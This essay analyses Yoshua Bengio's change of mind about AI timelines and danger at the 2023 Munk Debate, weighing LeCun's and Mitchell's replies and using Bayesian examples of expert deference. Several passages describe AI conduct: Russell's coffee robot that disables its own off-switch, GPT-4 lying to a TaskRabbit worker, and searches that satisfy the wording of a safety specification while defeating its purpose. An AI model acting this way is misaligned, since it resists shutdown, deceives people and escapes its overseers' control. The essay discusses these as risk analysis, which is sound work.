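# Yoshua Bengio's change of mind as an argument at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI

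## The debate and Bengio's account of his change of mind

Four researchers debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence, held at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after the argument, and the side that gains votes wins. Most of the audience still disagreed with the side that won this debate.

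Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the event as sold out. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Tegmark is a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and Mitchell studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute. Although they took opposite sides in the debate, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning. Nearly all recent AI is based on this method of training many-layered neural networks.

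According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about forty minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Video Highlight's machine summary of the recording, reports that after the rebuttals the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, read out a definition of existential risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It covers any risk that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second half of the definition widens the motion considerably, because it could include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The definition would still exclude a disaster that killed one person in a hundred and from which the rest recovered.

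The motion specified no date or probability, so the two sides could make claims that didn't contradict each other. The forum post *Munk debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying on stage, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." LeCun called the risk "negligible". Both statements can be literally true, since a risk of one in a billion is above zero and also negligible. The speakers disagreed about whether the risk is large enough, and near enough, to act on now, and Bengio's account of his change of mind bears on that question.

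### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 were

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Both are based on large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions rather than just continue a passage.

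People outside the field, and many inside it, were surprised that one program could hold a conversation, translate, write computer code and turn a lullaby into a sonnet. Griffiths interviewed all four speakers before the debate for The Hub, a Canadian outlet. Tegmark said in his interview that three years earlier most AI researchers had thought machines were decades away from mastering language and from passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. LeCun said in his that the advances had come two or three years before the public noticed them and had not surprised researchers much. Bengio's account of his own expectations is closer to Tegmark's view.

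In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that his immediate reaction to ChatGPT's release was to look for its failures. He found odd cases where the output made no sense, which suggested to him that the system was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, its successes impressed him more than its failures. The best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected, and in most cases ChatGPT could produce at least the appearance of reasoning. With GPT-4, he saw clear progress on reasoning itself. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data, without changing anything fundamental in the design.

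### The argument

According to von Wendt's summary, Bengio's distinctive point on stage was that he had worked in AI for a long time and had been convinced that superhuman AI was far off, but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Superhuman AI here means AI that clearly exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, while human-level AI, or AGI, means AI that can do about everything a human mind can do. Alone, Bengio's point only describes how his opinion changed. In his interview with The Hub and his written work from the same summer, he explains his reasoning, which is better than the one-line version.

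Bengio's argument begins with the claim that human-level AI is possible. "Your brain is a machine; it's a biological machine," he told Griffiths. If a physical system already does what human minds do, then no law of nature forbids another physical system from doing it, and the open question is when people will work out how. Two days after the debate, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio called this view of the brain a scientific consensus and added that he knew of no evidence that building machines as intelligent as people is impossible. This claim is modest, since it is compatible with human-level AI arriving in 2030 or in 2500.

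Bengio narrows the range with a point about scaling, the practice of making the same kind of system larger. He said in the interview that the recent advances "were not even scientific advances" and came only from more computing power and more data. A researcher who thinks that mastery of language needs several new ideas will expect to wait for them, since new ideas can't be produced on demand. If money and hardware bring the same ability without those ideas, the earlier estimate of how much was missing was too high. That gives some reason to suspect that similar estimates were too high as well.

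Bengio told Griffiths that current systems lack ingredients he calls "System 2", and he did not claim that scaling alone would supply them. The term comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast and intuitive thought and System 2 is slow and deliberate thought, which includes planning, thinking before acting and checking one's own thinking. He compared the chatbots of 2023 to impulsive machines that blurt out answers that are generally good but sometimes completely wrong. He said that many people, including him, were working on the gap, and that finding what was missing might take a few years or might take decades.

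One could object that the success of scaling tells us little about how soon someone will find an ingredient that scaling does not provide. Bengio addressed a version of this objection in the FAQ, where an imagined critic warns that researchers usually discover another mountain behind each one. "Very true," he answered, but his worry did not depend on scaling and engineering being enough. There might or might not be a major obstacle that nobody yet sees. Meanwhile, the success of ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into the search, and researchers were already working on every open problem the critic could name. I think this answer fairly defends the short end of the range as a real possibility, but it does not show that the short end is likely.

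Bengio also argued that society is slow to act, citing the decades the world had taken to do "not much" about climate change. Governments take years to write rules and longer to agree on them with each other, and safety research takes time as well. If preparation needs twenty or thirty years and superhuman AI might arrive in anything from three to thirty, waiting until the date is clear would leave too little time to prepare. This is why his remark that "even if it was 20 years into the future, I would be worried" matters most for judging the whole argument.

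To answer Bengio on timing alone, a critic would therefore have to argue with some confidence that human-level or superhuman AI will take much longer to arrive than it takes to prepare for it. Showing that his estimate of how long it will take to arrive is ten years too short would not be enough.

These steps don't establish that superhuman AI would be dangerous. They would support preparing just as early for something wonderful. The argument needs a separate premise about danger, and Bengio had also changed his mind about that.

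### Two changes of mind

In the interview, Bengio told Griffiths, "I changed my mind about the danger of superhuman AI," and gave the recent advances as the reason. Advances in what chatbots can do are evidence about when superhuman AI might come, but much less direct evidence about whether people could control it. Bengio did not separate these two questions in the interview, but his written accounts make it possible to distinguish them.

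Bengio wrote in the FAQ that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his estimate of when superhuman AI would arrive from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, which he called a 95% confidence interval. In the August essay, he gave an estimate for human-level AI instead, which had fallen from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. The near-identical ranges may reflect his view, which he credits to Hinton, that superhuman AI would follow from human-level AI almost automatically, because computers can copy what they have learned to one another at enormous speed, while speech carries about 39 bits per second.

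These figures are too rough to rely on, but they show where Bengio's expectations had moved. A 95% interval that ends at 20 years leaves at most a 5% chance for any later date, yet in the same FAQ he allowed that such projects might "take many more decades", and he had told Griffiths that he did not really know when it would happen. The direction of the change is clear enough, and so is the cause he named, though part of that cause was private. He had spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might close the System 2 gap, and he said that his estimate shifted as he considered this work alongside what he saw in ChatGPT.

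His change of mind about danger was slower and had a different source. Bengio wrote that he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that machines more capable than people could do great harm if their goals don't match ours. Bengio understood the argument but went on as before, and he gave several reasons. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He thought society would surely benefit greatly long before any danger arose. The eventual technology would also probably look quite different, so he saw little point in designing safety measures for it in advance.

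Most of those reasons depended on distance and no longer held once the distance shrank. But Bengio also described a less flattering reason, a habit of "looking the other way". He wrote that researchers like to think their work does good and find it painful to consider that it may not. Time's profile *Yoshua Bengio* reports that his first reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He was also wary of bias in his new view, writing in August that cognitive biases were most likely still at work in his thinking.

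During those months he came to worry about misuse. Language models had absorbed a great deal about people and society, and anyone could redirect a harmless model toward a harmful purpose by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) at almost no cost. He also worried about loss of control. He explained to The Hub that staying in existence and controlling its surroundings would help a system achieve almost any goal. People also find it very hard to specify what they want from a machine. A capable system could therefore work against its makers without anyone intending it. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, but after reading more of the research on AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable and that he and his colleagues were racing to build one anyway.

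Much of this reasoning was available in 2019, and Bengio had already encountered the claim about self-preservation and set it aside. ChatGPT made the claim feel urgent to him but did little to confirm it. His change of mind about timing was of a different kind, because he revised that forecast after something happened that he had not expected.

The FAQ contains a small formula that keeps the two apart. Bengio asked readers to assign four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change. P_A is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. P_B is the probability that, if so, someone will deliberately direct it toward catastrophe, and P_C that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the probability that existing defences will protect us even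 then. The risk of catastrophe is roughly

P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

where the middle term is the chance that at least one of the two bad things happens, treating them as independent. Take some invented figures: P_B and P_C at 50% each, and P_D at 80%. If P_A is 10%, the risk comes to 1.5%. Raise P_A to 50%, as a shorter timeline would, and the risk is 7.5%. Now leave the timeline alone and lower confidence in our defences from 80% to 50%, and it climbs to almost 19%. Someone who thinks the defences are nearly certain to hold gets a small number however soon the technology arrives. LeCun, who also thought human-level AI was achievable, was not far from that position.

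Even von Wendt, who was firmly on Bengio's side, missed the difference at first and listed 10 to 50% as Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to correct the error. The figure was for superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds, which Griffiths thought might be a record for the series. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so Griffiths tried a show of hands. He could not see a clear winner, called it a draw for the time being and promised to email ticket buyers a ballot. Von Wendt at first reported that 61% supported the motion after the debate, but the organisers' final tally was 64% for and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point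 swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

A three-point swing is very small, and the way the organisers collected the second vote makes it even weaker evidence of persuasion. The number of people who answered the email is unknown, and they may differ from those who voted by phone in the hall. Even with two separate random samples of 500 audience members, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to six points. The swing is also a net figure, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds, although Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had. A fifth of the audience could have switched in one direction and slightly more in the other. And since each voter gave a single answer after hearing all four speakers, the ballot cannot separate the effect of Bengio's story from that of everything else said that night.

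## Why LeCun and Mitchell were not persuaded

LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side for different reasons. Von Wendt noticed that they disagreed on many points, while Bengio and Tegmark thought almost alike. LeCun thought human-level AI might well arrive within decades but denied that it would be dangerous. Mitchell thought it was too far away for the danger to be worth taking seriously yet. A listener could therefore accept Bengio's view of the timing and still side with LeCun, or accept that superhuman AI would be dangerous and still side with Mitchell.

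LeCun and Mitchell said little directly about experts changing their minds. In the interviews Griffiths recorded for The Hub, LeCun talked about Hinton's change of mind, and Mitchell made a general remark about AI researchers who believe their own speculations too strongly. Neither discussed Bengio's change of mind, so how they would have answered his story mostly has to be inferred from their wider arguments.

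### LeCun: perhaps soon, but safe

LeCun thought ChatGPT surprised the public because people see a product come out on a particular day. Researchers had already known about the work behind it for two or three years, especially transformers (the network design behind modern language models). He granted only that very large models had properties that were "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising".

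This explains the public's reaction better than Bengio's. Bengio was a researcher too, and his laboratory had drawn the field's interest to attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Yet in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he wrote that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun recalled his own surprise that simple prediction works so well for text, after he had tried for at least ten years to do the same with video.

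LeCun may have been surprised earlier than Bengio was, which would fit what he told Griffiths. In that case, he is objecting only to when Bengio changed his mind. If the evidence was there in 2020, Bengio should have revised his forecast then, but the delay does not make the revised forecast wrong.

LeCun was more pointed about Hinton. He said his old friend "went through some sort of epiphany" a few months earlier, when he realised that human-level AI might be 20 years away instead of 50 or 100, and only then began to think about the consequences. LeCun added that others had been thinking about them for a long time and disagreed with Hinton.

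LeCun had certainly considered AI risk before 2023. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange from 2019 in which he argued about it at length with Stuart Russell. Bengio took part too. He pressed LeCun to answer Russell, summed up both sides, and wrote that nobody could be sure of giving machines the right values, though it seemed reasonable to expect that people would manage it. Hinton may have come late to the question, but Bengio had heard LeCun's replies four years before the Munk Debate and found them fairly reassuring at the time.

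By 2023 Bengio and LeCun had fairly similar views on when machines might become smarter than people. Bengio told Griffiths that LeCun was among the experts who thought this could happen in just a few years, and Tegmark suspected that LeCun had shortened his timeline a bit. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who sides with Bengio, puts LeCun's range at 5 to 20 years. But LeCun expected a different route, because he thought language models lacked essential components that other designs, including his own, would supply.

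So LeCun had to explain why an early arrival would not be dangerous. He mainly compared asking how to make human-level AI safe in 2023 to asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. Engineers later made jet engines extremely reliable through decades of hard work. According to Video Highlight's summary, he said on stage that developers would do the same with AI. They would build a system about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaves properly, and only then build a smarter one. They would not build any system that they could not make safe.

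LeCun is right that detailed safety engineering needs a design to work on. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying the ones that crashed, and LeCun had pointed out in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings. A crash kills the people on board, but everyone else can learn from it. Tegmark objected in his opening statement that repeated correction may work for weaker technologies but fail for superhuman intelligence, where the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct anything. LeCun's plan works if failures come early and stay small, but that is a forecast about AI that the history of turbojets cannot confirm.

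LeCun's assurance that people would simply stop is weaker. One of his examples was Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, which he said people abandoned because it was too dangerous. But the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space was a major reason, so governments were partly responsible for ending it. LeCun also told Griffiths that chatbots like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", but companies were selling them anyway. Bengio replied in 2024 that safety and profit often conflict, as they did with fossil fuels and thalidomide, and that developers can easily convince themselves they will find a solution in time.

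LeCun proposed a particular solution, which he called objective-driven AI. Such a system would use a model of the world to predict the results of different courses of action, rather than produce an answer word by word. It would then search for one that meets its objectives without breaking a set of safety constraints. Developers could build in something like empathy. They could also correct a bad objective directly, which nobody can do with another person.

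According to *Munk debate on AI*, Bengio replied that if LeCun was proposing solutions, he must believe "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". On its own this is a debating point, as Byrnes explains with a comparison to city fires. An outside observer can say that fires seldom spread through a modern city, because fire codes and fire departments prevent it, while the fire chief has to think about such fires constantly. Both are right, and LeCun was talking like the observer.

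LeCun told Griffiths that nobody had built his design and that "we don't know if it works", but shortly afterwards he said that he had a solution and so was not worried. By von Wendt's account, he put the risk on a level with an extinction-level asteroid strike, which Tegmark estimated at one in 100 million. In 2019 Bengio had guessed that LeCun would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem. The remaining one in a thousand is 100,000 times as large as Tegmark's asteroid figure, so many other safeguards would have to hold before the risk became that small. Bengio's reply is therefore a good argument against calling the risk "negligible", but not against the claim that engineers can solve the problem.

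In 2024 Bengio criticised this kind of design more directly. He imagined a system with a main goal, G, and a written safety specification, S, which only approximates what people want. If the system can easily reach G under every reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search harder, and a capable search is likely to find actions that satisfy the wording of S but defeat its purpose, much as a good legal team finds loopholes for a company. The objection applies directly to objective-driven AI, which works by searching for the best permitted action. It leaves open whether someone could write a good enough S, but it gives a reason to expect that wording that works for a weak system may fail for a strong one.

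LeCun's broadest argument was that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He said that baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies and evolved drives suited to them, while orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. He added that the smartest people generally aren't the ones who want to lead. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* quotes him as calling the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines".

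All of that could be true without answering Bengio, who worried that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Russell had made this point to LeCun in 2019 with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and a person will switch it off first with probability p. The robot's expected value is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it presses a button that disables the person without penalty. It will therefore press the button for any p above zero, even though it has no hatred or ambition.

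LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards, any more than carmakers leave out the brakes. He is right about the toy problem. If pressing the button carries a penalty c, the robot presses it only when c is smaller than p, so any penalty above 1 always stops it. But in practice, designers have to anticipate which actions need a penalty. LeCun had cited Facebook, his employer, as evidence that people can repair a bad objective, because it stopped maximising clicks once it saw the harm. Russell answered that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

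In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody in the exchange debated the right question, which is how probable it is that seeking power is a system's best plan, given what people believe about its possible objectives. That seems correct. LeCun had a good case that intelligence alone does not produce a drive for power, and Russell had a good case that a system can seek power without such a drive. Neither case establishes how probable power-seeking is, and LeCun needed that probability to be very low.

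LeCun argued that good people would prevail over those who misuse AI because they are more numerous and better funded, and so will have the more powerful AI. He compared this to the way social networks already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda. Bengio later pointed out that an attacker can have the advantage anyway. Someone could develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, and the defenders would then have to look for a cure while people died. Byrnes adds that the defenders will have no powerful good AI to use if nobody knows how to make one. These replies succeed, because having a majority helps only where defence is about as easy as attack.

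### Mitchell: no evidence that it is near

Mitchell had already taken this side in February 2021, when she argued against Russell in an episode of the Munk Debates podcast. Munk Debates' *Be it resolved* (2021) summarises her side's view as being that AI is nowhere close to human understanding and may never come close. ChatGPT appeared 21 months after the episode, and her view stayed roughly the same despite the systems that changed Bengio's mind.

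Mitchell was unpersuaded partly because of the field's record. She said on stage that people in the 1950s and 1960s made much the same predictions about superintelligent machines, and they were wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Simon was as eminent then as Bengio is now, and he too was extrapolating from programs that had impressed their builders. This record is the best objection in her case to Bengio's change of mind, because experts have drawn the same conclusion from striking progress before, and the progress then stalled. She did not explicitly use it that way.

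Tegmark answered that forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress, as most researchers' forecasts about language had. This is a fair correction. Large errors in both directions are a reason to distrust anyone's dates, including Bengio's 5 to 20 years. But Mitchell needed to be confident that the date is distant, and the unreliability of forecasts doesn't justify that confidence.

Byrnes argues that nobody should be more than 99% confident that AI will, or won't, gain a given ability within 30 years. Thirty years earlier, deep learning was obscure and people boasted of home computers with eight megabytes of memory. Byrnes agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but other researchers are already working on giving AI a better grasp of cause and effect, built-in knowledge of physics, or a body and a social life, any of which human-level AI might need.

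Byrnes also argues that 30 years is part of the foreseeable future, since people plan that far ahead for retirement, infrastructure and the climate. Mitchell never said how long her "foreseeable future" was. She told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, which is reasonable, but her disagreement with Bengio was about the coming decades. If she meant 10 years, she could be right and Bengio's case for starting preparations would still stand, but Byrnes's objection applies in full if she meant 50.

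Mitchell's point about fluency is harder to dismiss. She said people find it very hard not to see a system that talks in human language as thinking, and they project intelligence, goals and agency onto it whether or not it has them. So even an expert's amazement at ChatGPT might partly reflect this tendency. Mitchell also doubted that a system that learns passively from text could have the same kind of knowledge as people, who have learned about the world by acting on it since they were babies. Much of what they know is not written down on Wikipedia or anywhere else.

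She gave an example of how this inflates the evidence. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, and lied to the worker by claiming to have a visual impairment. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person was involved at every step. GPT-4 could not access the web or hire anyone. A human tester typed in the prompts and suggested using TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs.

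Her correction removes most of what made the story frightening, which was the idea that a program had acted on its own initiative. The tester suggested using the worker, but did not tell GPT-4 to lie. The episode is therefore weak evidence of independence, but somewhat better evidence that a language model can come up with a deception when one would help with its task.

It also has little bearing on Bengio, who formed his view by using the systems and looking for their failures. When Griffiths asked him whether the machines were really thinking, he replied, "I don't know if thought is occurring inside of you." He said it was an objective fact that they could solve puzzles that seem to require thought, including some that were not in their training data. This is a good answer to the charge of projection when it concerns abilities, because anyone can check whether a puzzle's solution is correct,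 but not when it concerns goals and desires, which people can easily imagine in a machine that has none.

Mitchell came closest to discussing changes of mind when Griffiths suggested that AI researchers might exaggerate the importance of their field. She agreed, saying that people want to believe their work affects the world and that some "believe their own speculations about what might happen too strongly". She added that calling your AI system powerful enough to destroy humanity was great marketing. She did not name Bengio, and the marketing remark applies less well to him, a professor asking for regulation, than to a company selling a product.

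The rest of Mitchell's remark could apply to Bengio, but the discomfort he described suggests the opposite motive, since he had built his career and identity on doing good through science. One could reply that it is also flattering to have helped create something that might end the world. Guesses about motive can support either conclusion, so this part of Mitchell's case is a weak argument against him.

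Mitchell also wanted evidence. She called the fears about AI unfounded speculation and compared them to unfounded fears about vaccines, which could also lead people to give up real benefits. She told Griffiths that human society has layers of institutions and technology that protect it against sudden shocks. In one standard scenario, a machine smarter than people at everything wipes them out because it misunderstood a request. Mitchell found this incoherent because a machine that smart would know what they meant.

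Byrnes has a convincing reply to the last of these. "Common sense" covers both knowing how things are and caring about doing what one should, and a person can know a lot without caring much. A clever sociopath knows that other people don't want to be robbed but may not care. A machine might likewise understand exactly what its makers wanted and have no motive to do it.

To make a general point about evidence, he asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien ships getting closer to Earth every year. Nobody could produce a mathematical model, tested against data, of the chance that the aliens will wipe people out, but it would still be absurd to call that chance negligible. Bengio similarly conceded in 2024 that nobody has quantitative models of future science and politics, and argued that policy therefore has to draw on expert judgement and on arguments that cannot be fully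 quantified.

This refutes Mitchell if she was asking for a validated model. But a sceptic can accept the story about the aliens and still say there is no evidence of a comparable threat from AI. Chartable's *Munk Debate on AI commentary David Foster*, a podcast commentary that sided with Mitchell, makes roughly that complaint when it says Bengio relied more on speculation about future technology than on evidence from current systems.

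Bengio had given a partial answer in his rebuttal on stage. He said there is no evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but there is clear evidence that AI systems have been getting more intelligent. That progress counts against Mitchell's confidence about timing, but it doesn't show how a superhuman system would behave. On that question, Bengio had mainly arguments to offer in June 2023. A year later he wrote that researchers had already detected signs of AI systems tending towards dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation and control over their surroundings.

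## What an expert's change of mind is evidence of

Nobody on stage disputed that Bengio had changed his mind. A listener can therefore treat the change as an observed fact and ask how far it should move their own opinion. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of methods for using expert opinion, traces this approach to work in the 1970s by Morris, who compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. An expert's probability summarizes what the expert knows, but the listener treats it as data, whose value depends on what they think of the expert. A listener who considers the expert hopeless will keep their original opinion.

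### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:4 mean one chance for a claim against four chances for its opposite, or 20%. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose a listener puts the odds of superhuman AI within 20 years at 1:4, or 20%. Suppose also that an expert in Bengio's position had a 60% chance of sharply shortening their timeline by mid-2023 if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so learning of the expert's update raises the listener's odds to 3:4, or 43%.

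If another expert independently makes the same update, the odds rise from 3:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. The updates are independent if, whether the claim is true or false, one expert's update makes the other's no more likely. An expert who merely repeats a colleague would do so whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3:4.

A third expert who saw the same evidence and did not change their mind would lower the odds. On the same assumptions, this expert had a 40% chance of keeping their view if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. That ratio of 0.5 reduces the odds from 9:4 to 4.5:4, a probability of 53%.

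An expert who keeps the same view offsets only part of the evidence from one who changes their mind, but those who don't change are easy to overlook because newspapers rarely report unchanged opinions. Suppose three out of ten experts changed their minds, all independently. A listener who hears only about those three reaches odds of 27:4, or a probability of 87%. If the listener also learns about the other seven, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the probability falls to about 5%.

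The answer also depends heavily on how often experts change their minds like this when the claim is false. If researchers regularly overreact to impressive demonstrations, as Mitchell's history of failed predictions suggests, that rate might be 50% rather than 20%. The ratio would then be 1.2, and Bengio's update would raise the listener's probability only from 20% to 23%.

Few listeners could defend any of these inputs. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, raises this problem for applying Bayes' rule to real experts. The listener needs an opinion in advance about every report an expert might make, and about how the experts depend on one another. The result also still depends on the layperson's ignorant starting point. Deference, which here means adopting the expert's probability, is much easier, but Roussos concedes that it fails when experts disagree. The example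 above is useful for finding out which facts about Bengio, Hinton and LeCun would matter, but it can't establish the probability of superhuman AI.

### How independent were they?

Bengio and Hinton are the obvious candidates for the two experts who changed their minds, but their judgments were far from independent. Both had spent their careers on neural networks, and they revised their timelines within the same few months, as the same kind of system improved. Bengio also knew Hinton's arguments and repeated one of them to Griffiths.

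Hinton's change of mind was still partly independent of Bengio's, because each man had to judge whether the new systems justified a shorter timeline and could have decided that they didn't. Bengio had also been working on the System 2 gap himself. If we give Hinton's update a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3 once Bengio's has been counted, the odds are 4.5:4 before we include the unmoved expert and 2.25:4, or 36%, afterwards.

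LeCun is a poor example of an expert who didn't change his mind, because his own timeline was about as short as Bengio's. Someone who already expected a result has no reason to update when it arrives. If LeCun had updated before ChatGPT's release, his calm in 2023 is not evidence that the claim is false. His disagreement was about danger and should be counted as evidence about that. Mitchell is a better example, since she thought human-level AI was far off both before and after ChatGPT.

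Most of Bengio's listeners had also seen ChatGPT, so they risked double counting. Suppose a listener had already doubled their odds after using it, from 1:4 to 2:4, and then heard Bengio. Multiplying by the full 3 would give 6:4, or 60%, and would count ChatGPT twice, once directly and once through Bengio's reaction to it. If Bengio had taken into account everything relevant about ChatGPT, the two pieces of evidence together should be worth a factor of 3, so his update should add only a factor of 1.5. The listener ends at 3:4, the same odds as someone who had heard Bengio but never seen ChatGPT. This listener learns from Bengio how an expert reads evidence that they both have.

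### More information or better judgement

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for trusting an expert. A "database expert" knows things the listener doesn't, while an "analyst expert" is better at working out what the shared information implies. The philosopher Adam Elga makes the same distinction with a weather forecaster in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). Ordinarily he defers to her on both counts, so if she gives rain a 60% chance, he does too. If she is drunk, she still has her data, but he should no longer trust her conclusions.

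He should also depart from her forecast if he knows something that she doesn't. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that he has been seeding the clouds. Elga's view is that he should believe what she would believe if someone told her about the seeding. In symbols, if P′ is her set of probabilities, H is rain and X is his extra information, he should adopt P′(H | X) instead of P′(H).

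Bengio's change of mind rested partly on evidence that his listeners could not inspect. He told The Hub that one reason for it was work he knew about "around the world to bridge the gap", including his own. But anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT, and other researchers knew its general design. For most of the evidence that changed his mind, Bengio's advantage was that he was better able to judge what it meant.

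This matters because LeCun had much the same advantage. If Bengio had simply known more, he could have told LeCun the missing facts and largely settled their disagreement. When two analysts disagree about shared evidence, the listener has to compare their judgement, and Elga says he has no substantive answer to how to rate an adviser's judgement.

Bengio was also better qualified to judge some parts of the question than others. He had spent decades learning what makes neural networks work, which prepared him well to judge what a new one shows about progress. But whether people could control a superhuman system, and whether institutions would stop someone from misusing it, depends on much besides how neural networks work. In June 2023 he was very able but new to the question of danger. He told Griffiths that he should have paid more attention to the link between intelligence and power, and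 that he had been thinking it through only "in the last few months".

### Why an early arrival need not be a dangerous one

Suppose Bengio's update persuades a listener to triple their estimate of the chance of superhuman AI within 20 years, from 20% to 60%. Under Bengio's formula, the risk from early superhuman AI also triples. But if the chance of catastrophe given such AI is one in a million, the risk rises only from 0.2 to 0.6 in a million, and LeCun could accept Bengio's timelines and continue to call the risk negligible.

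The natural reply is that the two factors are connected, because an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research and laws. The chance of catastrophe given superhuman AI should therefore be higher if it arrives early. Suppose that chance is 10% for an early arrival and 2% for a later one, and that superhuman AI will certainly come eventually. With a 20% chance of an early arrival, the total risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. With a 60% chance, it is 6.8%. The total roughly doubles rather than triples because a later arrival also carries risk. If extra time made no difference to safety, tripling the chance of an early arrival would leave the total unchanged.

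The reply therefore works only to the extent that more time makes AI safer. Bengio clearly thought it did. Under LeCun's step-by-step plan, a shorter timeline would make developers move faster but no more recklessly.

In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes sides with Bengio but criticizes the emphasis on dates. He writes that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. Yet all four debaters argued about timelines. He complains in particular that Bengio came close to conceding that nobody need worry unless superhuman AI is less than 20 years away, though he isn't sure Bengio believes this.

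This reads the motion correctly. In the calculation above, a listener who gives an early arrival no chance still faces a 2% risk. But Byrnes's meteor is already on course to hit, whereas the danger from superhuman AI is in dispute, and a century would give people a long time to learn how to avoid it. Bengio's timeline is therefore much more relevant to how urgently governments should act than to whether the threat exists. His case for preparing early also applied if superhuman AI was a long way off, which is quite different from the concession that Byrnes heard on stage.

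### Should listeners have moved earlier?

A month before the debate, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), which describes a pattern that Bengio's story fits closely. When a new model comes out, many people who had not been worried about AI try it and become worried. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But people who already expect AI to improve a great deal can work out now how worried they will be when it does, and Carlsmith argues that they should not wait until then to become worried.

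A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart", and who would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability of catastrophe today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% because GPT-6 still seems distant and unreal, they are leaving out their own expectation that it will probably be scary smart.

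So nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their own probability will grow x-fold. Someone at 1% should be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 10%. Carlsmith applies this to people who say they will stay below 1% until they see experts worrying. If such a person thought there was a 25% chance that eminent researchers would become alarmed, and knew that this would raise their own probability to 10%, they should already have been at 2.5% or more. Bengio's announcement should move this person only to the extent that they didn't expect it.

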